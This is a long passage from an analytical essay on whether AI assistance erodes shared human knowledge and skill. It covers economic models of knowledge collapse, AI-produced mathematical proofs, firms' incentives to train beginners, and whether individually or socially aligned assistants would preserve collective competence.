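A low elasticity gives only limited protection. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run payoff approaches zero as AI becomes perfectly accurate, even if the elasticity is below 4. With an elasticity of 2 and an AI precision of 10, people are right about their own situation 99.9% of the time, so an extra hour of study gains them practically nothing. Their payoff would eventually fall to about 0.02. That would take thousands of cohorts, but the payoff would already be down to about 0.25 after 100. A mandatory minimum of study would prevent this, because people would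 have to study that much regardless of what an extra hour gains them.

Measuring the elasticity would be hard. Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying workplaces that adopt AI at different times and recording how much people contribute to public forums, documentation and shared software. They define elasticity as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its own reward, and the two can differ a lot. In the example, the arrival of AI with a precision of 1 reduces effort by 84% if the elasticity of effort to its reward is 5, and by about half if it is 2. But researchers who saw effort fall by half couldn't infer an elasticity of 2 without also knowing how much the AI had reduced the benefit of effort. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that their design would not recover the model's parameter, and warn that it would capture only people's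 first reaction, whereas the long-run outcome depends on how people behave after norms and institutions have adjusted.

Their version of the model also differs from the original in that AI's advice gets worse as general knowledge shrinks, because the AI draws on that knowledge too. This affects the conclusion, because less accurate advice gives people a reason to study again. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a similar feedback, in which AI displaces workers at first and some of them return as data quality deteriorates. The original model lacks this feedback because AI's precision stays the same even when general knowledge has vanished. If future AI does depend on what people continue to discover, general knowledge may stop declining well before it reaches zero. The better AI gets at learning without people, the weaker this feedback becomes, although such AI could also add to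 general knowledge.

### People whose job is to preserve knowledge

Everyone in the model learns for their own benefit and adds to general knowledge only as a side effect. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (Robbins, 2026) points out that many people add to it on purpose. Robbins borrows from evolutionary anthropology, where Kristen Hawkes and colleagues have argued that grandmothers shaped human evolution by helping to provide for their descendants. She reports that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Senior professionals play a similar role when they teach, write textbooks or set standards. AI that answers users' questions doesn't remove their reason for doing this work, because they don't do it to get answers for themselves.

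Robbins is right that the mathematics changes if a group of people adds a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge every period, regardless of AI. The stock can then never settle at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same result for an inflow of knowledge from AI, and both inflows enter the equation in the same way.

The benefit depends on the size of the inflow. In the worked example, people added 2.5 units a period before AI, and practically nothing once AI reached a precision of 3. An inflow of 0.001 would hold the long-run payoff at about 0.24, far below the original 0.69. But an inflow of only 0.16, about 6% of what the whole population used to contribute, would bring it back to 0.69. The stock of general knowledge would be 1.2 instead of 3.9, but better advice about people's own situations would make up for the loss. The 6% could be much higher or lower with other numbers, but the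 example shows that a community can lose most of its general knowledge without being worse off, and that a small group of dedicated people might be enough to prevent a disaster.

Assuming a fixed inflow is fair for the next couple of decades, but weaker after that, because the inflow depends on new people becoming experienced. Today's senior doctors and engineers learned on ordinary cases. If AI handles those cases, there may be nobody to take over when they retire. Robbins cites a model by Enrique Ide in which automating beginners' tasks interrupts this succession.

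Time that AI saves could also produce such an inflow. Kallel and El Louadi argue that an assistant might help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report, or a developer turn a quick fix into documentation that others can use. Each hour of work would then add more to the stock, even if people worked fewer hours. Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model has a fixed list of what counts as knowledge, so it includes the skills people lose but not new ones, such as judging a machine's output. Both criticisms seem fair. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which effort and general knowledge are less tightly linked, but even there people can't choose to spend time writing for the public.

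In the example, people would need to spend only a sixteenth of the old effort on public contributions to stay as well off as before. But each person would still gain nothing noticeable from her own contribution, so she may well spend the saved time on private work or leisure. Redirecting effort solves the problem only if something like reputation, a salary or pleasure in the work gives people a reason to contribute.

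AI can also help people pool what they learn. In the model, a larger pool always makes people better off and collapse less likely, but the risk of collapse falls slowly as the pool grows. With the example's α, and once the community is very large, ten times as many contributors raise the complete-collapse threshold by only about 0.9. Acemoglu and colleagues also let the pool grow as AI gets more accurate, but the stock of shared knowledge still falls towards zero unless the pool grows at least about twelvefold for each extra unit of AI precision. A larger pool also may not be a better one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning, and replacing several specialised AIs with a single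 global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

### AI that adds to general knowledge

The basic model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues drop it in an extension on "synthetic data", meaning knowledge that AI generates without human effort. They expect this to work best where a machine can check the results, as in games, searches for faster algorithms and formal proofs. AI then contributes a fixed amount each period, τ<sub>syn</sub>, and the law of motion becomes

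1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + λ<sub>G</sub>*Ie* + τ<sub>syn</sub>) + Σ².

The stock now stays above zero. More accurate advice still reduces human effort and lowers the long-run stock, as long as τ<sub>syn</sub> stays the same. But the same progress that makes AI better at advising users has also made it better at discovery. If both abilities improve together, the stock can rise while people learn less and less.

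AI is already contributing new knowledge in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in a few months of 2026. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's Claude models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It is plainly wrong to assume that AI contributes nothing to this field, and a large contribution looks more realistic.

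Mathematics is also unusual because, as djbinder notes, a theorem stays proven. In the model's terms Σ² is zero, so the stock of knowledge can't shrink even if every mathematician stopped working. In medicine and finance, germs evolve and markets change, so people or AI have to keep observing them. A program can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a new treatment works may take years. The results in mathematics therefore show that AI can produce general knowledge, but not that it can keep up with a changing world unaided. AI that ran its own experiments might be able to keep up too, and the case for collapse would then be weak almost everywhere.

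### Whether AI's knowledge counts as human competence

In the model, anyone can use all general knowledge immediately and without effort. *X* therefore measures what knowledge is available to people, not what they understand. If everybody in a society had access to correct theorems but nobody could follow a proof, *X* and the payoff would both be high. That society might still have lost the know-how to run its own affairs, and so meet the definition of enfeeblement.

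*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No one is going to read 17 million lines, but people who need only the fact itself can now be certain that the hypothesis is true.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof should do more than show that a theorem is true. Traditionally, mathematicians could in principle check a proof themselves without trusting anybody, and it gave them ideas they could use elsewhere. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, makes a similar point by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not just theorems. "Empty" goes too far, since knowing that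 the Riemann hypothesis is true is a large gain, and Lean provides a check that doesn't rely on trusting the AI. But we could still end up with a library of correct theorems that nobody can explain.

AI's discoveries needn't reduce human understanding either. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes the author about 50% more productive at mathematics. Having to understand the results limits how fast people can go, but dynomight thinks they could go a lot faster than they do now and still keep up. If AI produces 100 times as many theorems and people come to understand twice as many as before, they would understand a much smaller share of mathematics but would not be enfeebled, because they would know more of it. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), similarly argues that the aim should be to enlarge public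 knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved so that mathematicians can go on working as they are used to.

The danger is that fewer people will want to do the work of understanding. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan worries that young people won't put in years of difficult study if they have little chance of contributing anything original. Some fields could keep their papers but lose the people who can read, question and teach them. Sadhukhan says he doesn't know how many people AI will discourage and how many it will lead to aim higher. He argues that the loss would matter even if AI kept producing excellent mathematics, because in a crisis caused by AI, people would need to be able to reason about it without AI's help.

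This incentive works differently from the one in the model. Mathematicians usually prove theorems partly for pleasure and partly for credit, rather than to settle a private matter, and the credit rewards them for producing something that everyone can use. AI reduces that reward by proving theorems first. Bessis describes a small case from before AI, in which he announced a result on a conference slide but never wrote out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

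In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes a scenario, which he says is not a prediction, in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls anyway. Universities keep rewarding papers, so people use AI to produce papers that no one reads, not even their named authors. He already sees signs of trouble. Questions and answers have both declined on MathOverflow, a public website for research mathematicians, and he thinks AI is probably a large part of the reason for the decline since early 2025. Several colleagues have told him they no longer want to discuss unfinished work, because someone with a good model could complete it from a few key ideas.

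A mathematician who keeps her ideas to herself, like the programmer who solves a new bug in a private chat, may be as skilled as ever. In the model's terms, *I* falls while *e* stays the same. The theorems are not at risk, but people pick up understanding largely in conversation, so it depends on mathematicians still having a reason to talk.

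## Why employers may train too few beginners

A mathematician can keep studying on her own, but in most professions people become experts only if an employer first takes them on as beginners. The supply of experts therefore depends partly on whether firms find training worth the money. If other firms get much of the benefit of that training, each firm may train fewer beginners than would be best for the industry as a whole.

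### General and firm-specific training

The economist Gary Becker (1964) distinguished between general and firm-specific training. Firm-specific training, such as learning to run one factory's unusual machines, is useful only to the employer who provides it. General training, such as learning to draft contracts, is equally useful to other employers. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example that if Goldman Sachs spends millions on training analysts, JPMorgan can hire them once they are good at the job.

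In Becker's theory, experts in a perfectly competitive labour market earn as much as they produce, so trainees get the whole benefit of general training. They therefore have good reason to pay for it, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. *Beyond Becker* explains that, on this theory, people get the right amount of training as long as they can pay for it. They get too little only if they can't raise the money, and the remedy may then be better loans, not subsidies. So poaching alone doesn't prove that there is an externality, because somebody must also benefit from the training without paying for it.

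Employers may train too few beginners if experts earn less than they produce, for example because changing jobs is difficult. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that firms may then pay for general training, since pay rises less than productivity as workers become more skilled, and the employer keeps the difference. But if a worker leaves, her next employer keeps that difference, and neither she nor the firm that trained her had any reason to consider that employer's profit when deciding on training.

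### How routine work paid for training

Firms have long trained beginners, partly because they did useful work. Garicano writes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. The fee covers her salary and some of the cost of teaching her, and she accepts lower pay in return for the skills she picks up. AI can now review the same documents in minutes.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect an industry. Suppose training a beginner takes two years and costs a firm $300,000, of which $160,000 is her pay and $140,000 is her senior colleagues' time. Her routine work during training is worth $250,000, so the net cost is $50,000. For the next ten years, she brings in $60,000 a year more than her pay, or $600,000 in total, wherever in the industry she works. She has a one-in-four chance of staying with the firm that trained her, so the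 firm can expect to get $150,000 back. After the net cost of training, it gains $100,000 on average, so it keeps hiring beginners.

Then an AI becomes available that can do the routine work for $50,000. The beginner does it as well as before, but her work is now worth only that much. The net cost of training her rises to $250,000, and the firm still expects only $150,000 back. It would lose $100,000 on each beginner, so it stops hiring them. Yet the industry's firms would together gain $350,000 from each beginner one of them trained. Each firm would like the others to do the training, and eventually none of them can find experts.

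The beginner could prevent this by accepting $100,000 less over the two years, which would leave her with $30,000 a year to live on. If she expects to earn enough as an expert, the pay cut is a good investment, and the firms don't have to agree on anything. But she may have no savings, and a bank may refuse to lend to her because it can't repossess what she has learned. The law may also forbid such low pay.

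### When an apprenticeship still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, modelled how firms get around this difficulty. A novice has no money, and nobody can hold her to a promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for training. The firm teaches her gradually to give her a reason to stay. The firm profits most by first teaching her, for free, enough to produce about 37% (1/*e*) of a full expert's output. She then earns the rest of her training by working.

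A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose an expert produces $300,000 a year and people discount the future at 10% a year. A novice can leave at any time and earn whatever she can produce. She will keep working without pay only if becoming an expert later is worth at least as much to her as leaving now. So with *t* years of training left, the firm can teach her enough to produce at most $300,000 × *e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup> a year.

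A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of free labour, but the novice has to start at a lower level. The labour from an apprenticeship of *T* years is worth $300,000 × *T* × *e*<sup>−0.1*T*</sup> to the firm at the outset. This is highest when *T* is 10, in which case she starts at a level of about $110,000 a year and her labour over the ten years is worth $1.1 million. The firm could teach her everything much sooner, but she would then leave.

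*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds an AI that does the simplest tasks and may also make experts more productive. A novice who knows less than the AI has nothing to sell, so her paid-for training has to start above the AI's level. The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who can only just outperform the AI. If this ratio is above *e*, training novices is at least as profitable as it was before AI, and it takes a fixed time. If the ratio is lower, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then end it.

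In the simplified version, suppose AI matches a novice who produces $200,000 a year, while experts still produce $300,000. The ratio of expert to AI output is 1.5, so the apprenticeship shrinks to about four years and is worth $810,000 to the firm. This may be an improvement, since ten years was longer than necessary. But if AI can produce $273,000 a year, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the apprenticeship lasts less than a year and is worth about $260,000. If recruiting a novice and settling her in costs $500,000, the firm won't hire novices. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, also warns that collapse is more likely when these initial costs are high.

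AI that makes experts more productive has the opposite effect. If AI matches a novice who produces $200,000 but raises experts' output to $900,000, the ratio of the two outputs is 4.5. The apprenticeship again lasts ten years and is now worth $3.3 million. Luis Rayo describes the two effects as being in a race in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that this model contains no externality. If the apprenticeship collapses, the loss falls on the novice and the senior, who would both have liked a deal but couldn't enforce one. A loan or an enforceable promise could solve their problem without involving any other firm.

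### Which experts beginners learn from

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can do harm even if every beginner still finds a job. His model is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down and must learn by working with an expert. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a beginner and then as an expert. An expert needs several beginners for the routine tasks that machines can't do, and each beginner becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for. Beginners compete for places with the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay can't fall below zero. The very best experts therefore have more applicants than places even though they pay nothing.

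If each working expert needs *n* novices, there are only enough novices for the best 1/*n* of experts. Each of these experts passes her skill on to *n* novices, while the skills of the rest are lost. In the long run, output grows by a factor of *n*<sup>θ</sup> per period, where θ is larger if outstanding experts are more common. Automating more of the routine tasks reduces *n*.

In Ide's illustration, *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the newly automated tasks better and the novices they replace go to work for experts who previously had none. But growth falls from 30% to 10% per period. Three periods later, output is slightly below what it would have been without the additional automation, and the gap then widens. At the illustration's discount rate, people's total income is more than a sixth lower, even before subtracting the cost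 of the machines.

Novices in this example used to learn from the top 59% of experts and now learn from the top 83%, so on average they have worse teachers and become worse teachers themselves. Statistics on the number of junior jobs would not show this, because nobody in the example is unemployed.

The best experts automate too much because novices can't pay them what a training place is worth. A place may be very valuable to a novice and to the people she will later teach, but she can offer only free labour, and a machine does the work better. Like the collapse in Garicano and Rayo's model, this is a failure of financing, but it also slows the spread of good practice through the whole economy.

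The harm disappears if AI saves top experts enough time to run more projects and take on more beginners in total. AI that creates new work for beginners also speeds up growth, and automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but that evidence doesn't show which experts end up hiring the displaced beginners.

### A trap for a whole industry

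Afrouzi and colleagues describe an externality that better loans would not remove. In their model, workers learn from the tasks they do, their skills are useful throughout the industry, and they become managers once they have learned enough. Managers use technology to create new tasks, which gives beginners more to learn from. Each firm is too small to affect how quickly workers in the industry learn, so it ignores their learning when it automates a task. One worker can't change the firm's decision by accepting less pay, because the saving is too small.

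If beginners can learn enough on the job, the same industry can settle into either of two stable states. In one, cheaper technology helps managers create more tasks, so beginners learn faster and become better managers. In the other, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", firms automate so much that learning slows, and cheap enough technology can stop it.

Output and workers' lifetime welfare are lower in the low-learning state, but firms' profits are about the same in both states. In the earlier numerical example, employers would gain $350,000 per beginner by agreeing to train, so a trade association might organise such an agreement. In this model, employers would gain almost nothing from one, and nearly all the loss falls on workers.

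### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

Two US studies that Ide summarises found that employment fell among junior workers but not senior ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, notes that the 9% reduction came mainly from slower hiring, while promotions of existing staff rose.

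*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Part of the fall in earnings came from a shift towards lower-paying sectors. That would fit Ide's concern about worse first jobs, although beginners don't necessarily learn less in lower-paid jobs.

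The largest number comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary co-founded. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

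AI may not be the main cause. The report also mentions higher interest rates, which make expansion more expensive, and the end of a pandemic hiring boom that left some firms overstaffed. A firm in either position might well stop recruiting and keep its experienced staff. The 1.5 million figure is the distance from a trend line, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. It also covers white-collar workers of all ages.

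Irwin and Brown give a more specific figure from the same report. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. This is a small drop, equivalent to a normal share of 20% falling to about 19%, and the average includes the boom years.

The two studies that Ide summarises are stronger evidence against the rival explanations, because they compare workers or firms over the same period and their estimates hold up after controlling for several wider economic trends. But the firms that adopted AI quickly may also have over-hired the most, which is hard to rule out completely.

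Evidence from other countries is less consistent. Ide cites research from Brazil in which AI seemed to displace young office workers but help young production workers, and research from Denmark that found little effect on earnings. *AI Adoption and Workplace Training* (2024) found that German firms that adopted AI took on more apprentices, although its data cover 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, firms wouldn't necessarily be training too few people. If AI will soon do most of the experts' work too, a profession needs fewer beginners. Steady employment of senior staff shows that firms still want experts now, but it is weak evidence of how many they will want by the time today's beginners would have finished learning.

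### Whether the market would restore the supply

Defenders of specialisation count on high pay to attract learners when experts are scarce, and that pay can be enormous. Garicano quotes one of Anthropic's founders defending $100 million pay packages for AI researchers as cheap for the value the researchers create.

But the higher pay goes to the expert, not to the firm that trained her. In the earlier example, if experts' pay rose by $60,000 a year and their output stayed the same, the firm's return on training would vanish, and it would be even less willing to hire a beginner. The shortage leads to more training only if an expert's value to her employer rises faster than her pay, or if beginners can use their future earnings to pay for training now.

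A long contract is one way to do this. If the beginner in the example committed to staying for five years after her training, the firm would earn $300,000, which more than covers the $250,000 cost. Employers can't force people to keep working, so the contract would probably make her repay the cost if she left early. That would make it hard for her to leave a bad boss or a job that doesn't suit her. According to Kellogg Insight, making apprentices repay their training through years of lower pay would cost them a lot.

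Trainees could also pay for more of their education before they start work. Rayo suggests that universities teach students enough general principles to be more useful than AI on their first day. This is more promising for knowledge that a lecturer can explain than for the tacit knowledge in Ide's model. Competing firms could share the cost of training, as Silicon Continent proposes, though without a levy or subsidy a firm could refuse to contribute and still hire the workers the others had trained. AI could also make teaching cheaper. In the example, if an AI tutor cut the cost of senior colleagues' time from $140,000 to below $40,000, firms would start training again without any new contract.

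Any of these might work, but perhaps only after a long delay. If firms stop hiring beginners today, they still have their current experts, so pay may not rise much until many of those experts retire. Replacements may then take ten years to train, and teaching them will cost more because the remaining experts' time will be more expensive. The market could also overshoot. Afrouzi and colleagues describe a model by Friebel and others in which firms swing between having many juniors and few as they adjust to AI.

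A firm that trained experts ahead of the shortage would also need some way to stop desperate rivals from hiring them.

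## What AI aligned to a single user would do about shared skill

If a law firm expected to lose $100,000 on every beginner it hired, an AI that served only that firm would correctly tell it to stop hiring them, even if the industry's firms together would gain $350,000 from each one. Premise 5 is that personal assistants would do the same with individual people's skills, helping each user as well as possible but leaving shared competence below the level everyone would choose jointly. Whether the premise is true depends on what it means to serve a user.

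### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of AI alignment. A directly aligned AI pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that controls it, regardless of the effects on others. A socially aligned AI pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people active on a social network, as he intended, but also makes politics more polarised. If the polarisation dismays Mark, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care, the same system is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

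Externalities account for the difference. A socially aligned AI has to give them their proper weight, but it doesn't have to eliminate them. Korinek and Balwit think that an AI that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having. By the same reasoning, a socially aligned assistant could let nearly everyone give up mental arithmetic.

In the law article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also argues that aligning an AI with one person is too narrow a goal. One of Kolt's examples is an AI that runs an online business and charges some customers unfairly high prices, or buys products that do great damage to the environment. Enfeeblement fits this pattern less well, because an assistant that drafts a contract directly affects only the lawyer who asked for it. The loss to others comes years later, when strangers miss out on free help because of what the lawyer never learned.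 They never had a right to that help, so a rule against harming third parties would probably not cover its loss.

### The size of the gap

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out that a society should keep adding to a public good until the benefits of one more unit, summed over everyone who enjoys it, equal the cost of that unit.

Suppose a little more practice by one user costs her *MC* and benefits person *j* by *MB*<sub>j</sub>. If she is person 1, an AI that serves only her recommends more practice until *MB*<sub>1</sub> = *MC*. Samuelson's condition is

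*MB*<sub>1</sub> + *MB*<sub>2</sub> + … + *MB*<sub>n</sub> = *MC*.

The formula *nvP′(X) = c*, for a system that *n* identical people depend on, is a special case of this.

In the 1,000-person game, an AI that serves only its user compares the 4.02 she gains from keeping the skill with the 10 she gives up to keep it, and advises her to drop it. Keeping it would also bring the other 999 people 19.98 in total. By Samuelson's reasoning, the right comparison is between the total gain of 24 and the 10 she gives up, so everyone should keep the skill. The AI is right about its user's own gains and losses, so understanding her better would not make it count the 19.98 that goes to others.

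But serving a user can mean more than looking after her private payoff. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might be aligned with, including a person's instructions, interests and values. These can lead to different advice in the game.

### Instructions and long-term interests

An AI that only follows instructions checks the official figures when its user asks, and teaches her to check them when she asks for lessons. It offers no advice of its own, so she decides for herself whether to keep the skill. If she knows the numbers in the game, she drops the skill. If she has misjudged her own interests, the AI helps her act on the mistake. The chess students who could ask for a tip whenever they wanted had this kind of AI.

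An AI could instead serve its user's long-term interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and shouldn't encourage her to rely on it when that isn't in her interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. But if she has said she wants to get better at programming, Claude should take that into account.

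In the 1,000-person game, this AI would also advise its user to drop the skill. She would endorse the advice on reflection, because the 4.02 already includes all the benefit she will ever get from keeping the skill. The advice changes only if she has overlooked something. Suppose the skill will bring her another 7 in later life, but she is too short-sighted to care about that benefit. Its full value to her is then 11.02, more than the 10 she gives up to keep it, so the AI advises her to keep it.

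If all 1,000 users make this mistake and their AIs correct it, everyone keeps the skill and gets 29 instead of 8. A good long-term adviser can therefore prevent enfeeblement without considering anyone but its user. This works only for skills worth keeping for the user's own benefit. If the overlooked benefit were 3 instead of 7, keeping the skill would bring the user 7.02, and the AI would still tell her to drop it.

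Claude's constitution also asks Claude to consider people other than its user and ranks ethical behaviour above helpfulness, so Anthropic isn't aiming for purely individual alignment. But its test for reliance is whether it is good for the person who relies on Claude. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and whether to learn to program looks like such a decision. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. An AI with these priorities would refuse to help its user cheat a stranger, but it would probably not urge her to spend years studying so that each of 999 strangers could gain 0.02.

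### Users who care about other people

Most people do care about others to some extent, and an AI that served its user's considered values would have to take that into account. Banerjee, in *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, models such people. Each of them wants to maximise their own welfare plus α times the total welfare of everyone else in the group. A person with an α close to 0 hardly considers others, and a person with an α close to 1 cares about each of them almost as much as about herself. The AI of person 1 should then recommend practice until

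*MB*<sub>1</sub> + α(*MB*<sub>2</sub> + … + *MB*<sub>n</sub>) = *MC*.

If α were 1, this would be Samuelson's condition. In the game, keeping the skill is worth 4.02 + 19.98α to the user, which exceeds 10 once α is above about 0.30. A person who cares that much would give up $3 to get a stranger $10. Many people would do that for a friend, but probably fewer would do it for a stranger.

Banerjee proves that a more altruistic group provides more of the public good. But if everyone contributes, the group still provides less than a planner who counted everybody equally would. In the 1,000-person game, an α of 0.31 has the same effect as an α of 1 because people can only keep the skill or drop it. If they could choose how much to practise, they would generally practise too little at 0.31.

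Banerjee also finds that a group can provide too much of a public good if some members don't contribute. In the model, rich people who can't give money to the poor directly may help them by paying for more of the public good, even when the poor would rather have the money. Experts who care about the public could make a similar mistake by preserving a skill that people need less than they need cash.

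Weak concern may be enough if one person's skill helps very many people. If a million people each gained 0.02 from it, an α of only 0.0003 would justify keeping the skill. But in practice, another skilled person adds less when there are already many. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that if people give only because they care about the result, the share who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. This would be fine for skills that need only a few experts, provided that enough people remain and they are skilled enough.

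Because the result doesn't match how people behave, Andreoni took it as evidence that those who give to charity must have other motives too. One is what he calls a "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving, whatever the gift achieves. Pride in a skill could work the same way. If pride in being able to check the figures is worth 6 to someone, her AI should advise her to keep the skill, however many other people have it.

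Someone who cares only about results may see no point in keeping a skill alone, and her AI may have to agree. Suppose the shared benefit of 20 appears only if at least 300 people have the skill, because a smaller group can't keep a training school open. If nobody else has it, keeping it makes her 6 worse off and helps no one. Her AI should advise her to drop it even if she cares about each stranger as much as about herself. The other 999 people get the same advice, so everyone ends up with 8. But if 299 others had already kept the skill, her AI would advise her to keep it too, even if she were completely selfish.

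A thousand perfect altruists, each with a perfectly loyal AI, can still fail to coordinate if none of them has any reason to expect the others to act. This complicates Korinek and Balwit's remark that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the social alignment problem, which may be true of one altruist who controls everything and knows what society wants.

### One rule for every AI

An AI could get around this by following the rule that its user would want every AI to follow. Each user gets 8 if all AIs advise dropping the skill, and 22 if they all advise keeping it and the users comply. Every user prefers the second rule, so each AI tells its user to keep the skill. This works whether or not the user cares about strangers, and also when the shared benefit requires at least 300 skilled people.

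Following the rule can leave her worse off if other people's AIs don't follow it. If hers is the only one that does, she gets 2.02 in the original game and everyone else gets 8.02. She would want her AI to give this advice only if at least 300 others kept the skill too. An AI that first checks what the others will do is already coordinating with them, perhaps through an agreement. An AI that follows the rule regardless of what the others do isn't individually aligned in the sense of premise 5, because it makes its user worse off for the sake of benefits to others that she may not care about.

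Asking what would happen if everyone did the same thing can also produce the wrong rule. In the version of the game where 100 skilled people can provide the whole shared benefit, everyone gets 22 if they all keep the skill, but the average is 27.4 if only 100 do. A better rule would choose the 100, perhaps by lottery. All the users would agree to the lottery beforehand, since even the people it picks would get 22 instead of 8. But each person picked would then do better by backing out.

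People may also want different rules. Korinek and Balwit point out that there is no general way to combine people's rankings of several options into one consistent ranking for society. For example, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They therefore say a socially aligned AI should respect only preferences on which society broadly agrees, and they expect larger groups to agree on less. Nearly everyone would agree that somebody should be able to restart the power grid, but they might not agree on who should spend years learning how, and an AI would need that answer to advise a particular person on whether to learn.

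A large developer could choose one rule for all its users. Kolt suggests that when a company's AI has an immense number of users, serving all of them may amount to serving the public. In the original game, a developer with more than 300 users would maximise their combined welfare by having them all keep the skill. Its AI would then serve its users jointly instead of separately. But each user could still gain about 6 by switching to a rival's AI that let her drop the skill.

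### Would machines learn that people don't want to be enfeebled?

In answer to the worry about enfeeblement, Russell told 80,000 Hours that people "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled", so a machine that existed only to satisfy human preferences would take this into account. It would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a helpful machine must do everything for people.

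How far it answers premise 5 depends on whose skill people want to preserve. If each person wants to stay capable herself, keeping a skill is worth more to her than the game assumes. An extra 6 would be enough for every AI to keep its user in practice without coordination. That seems realistic for things like tying shoelaces, reading or thinking a problem through, but few people want to be able to restart a substation by hand themselves.

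Someone may instead want to live in a society where people still know how to run the power grid. Other people's skill can satisfy this wish as well as her own, and whether she practises hardly affects whether society keeps the skill. An AI that served only her would leave the practice to others, and their AIs would do the same for them. Nobody might learn how the grid works, even if everyone sincerely wanted humanity to stay competent and had an AI that knew this.

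Russell may have in mind a machine that serves everyone. His first principle is that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and he doesn't limit these to one user's. A machine that counted everybody's preferences would weigh 24 against 10 in the game and try to preserve the skill. But it would be socially aligned, so it wouldn't be a counterexample to premise 5. Korinek and Balwit note that in *Human Compatible* Russell wants machines to have objectives aligned with "our own" but doesn't make clear who "we" are.

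Even a socially aligned machine would have to learn what people want, and Russell expects it to learn this mainly from their behaviour. But behaviour is a poor guide in a collective action problem. All 1,000 people in the game drop the skill, and they would also drop it if they didn't care about losing it. The machine would need other evidence, such as how people vote or answer surveys. The parents who had heard a warning about AI, for instance, were still willing to pay for AI, though most of them favoured a ban. Russell also expects machines to learn about human preferences from books, where the fear of helplessness is easy to find.

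People's preferences may change as well. Russell said in the same interview that scientific curiosity grew out of thousands of years of culture and isn't natural. A generation that never needed it might not miss it, and a machine that followed that generation's preferences would have no reason to bring it back. Großmann calls this general problem "performative target shift", in which AI changes the values that people later use to judge it.

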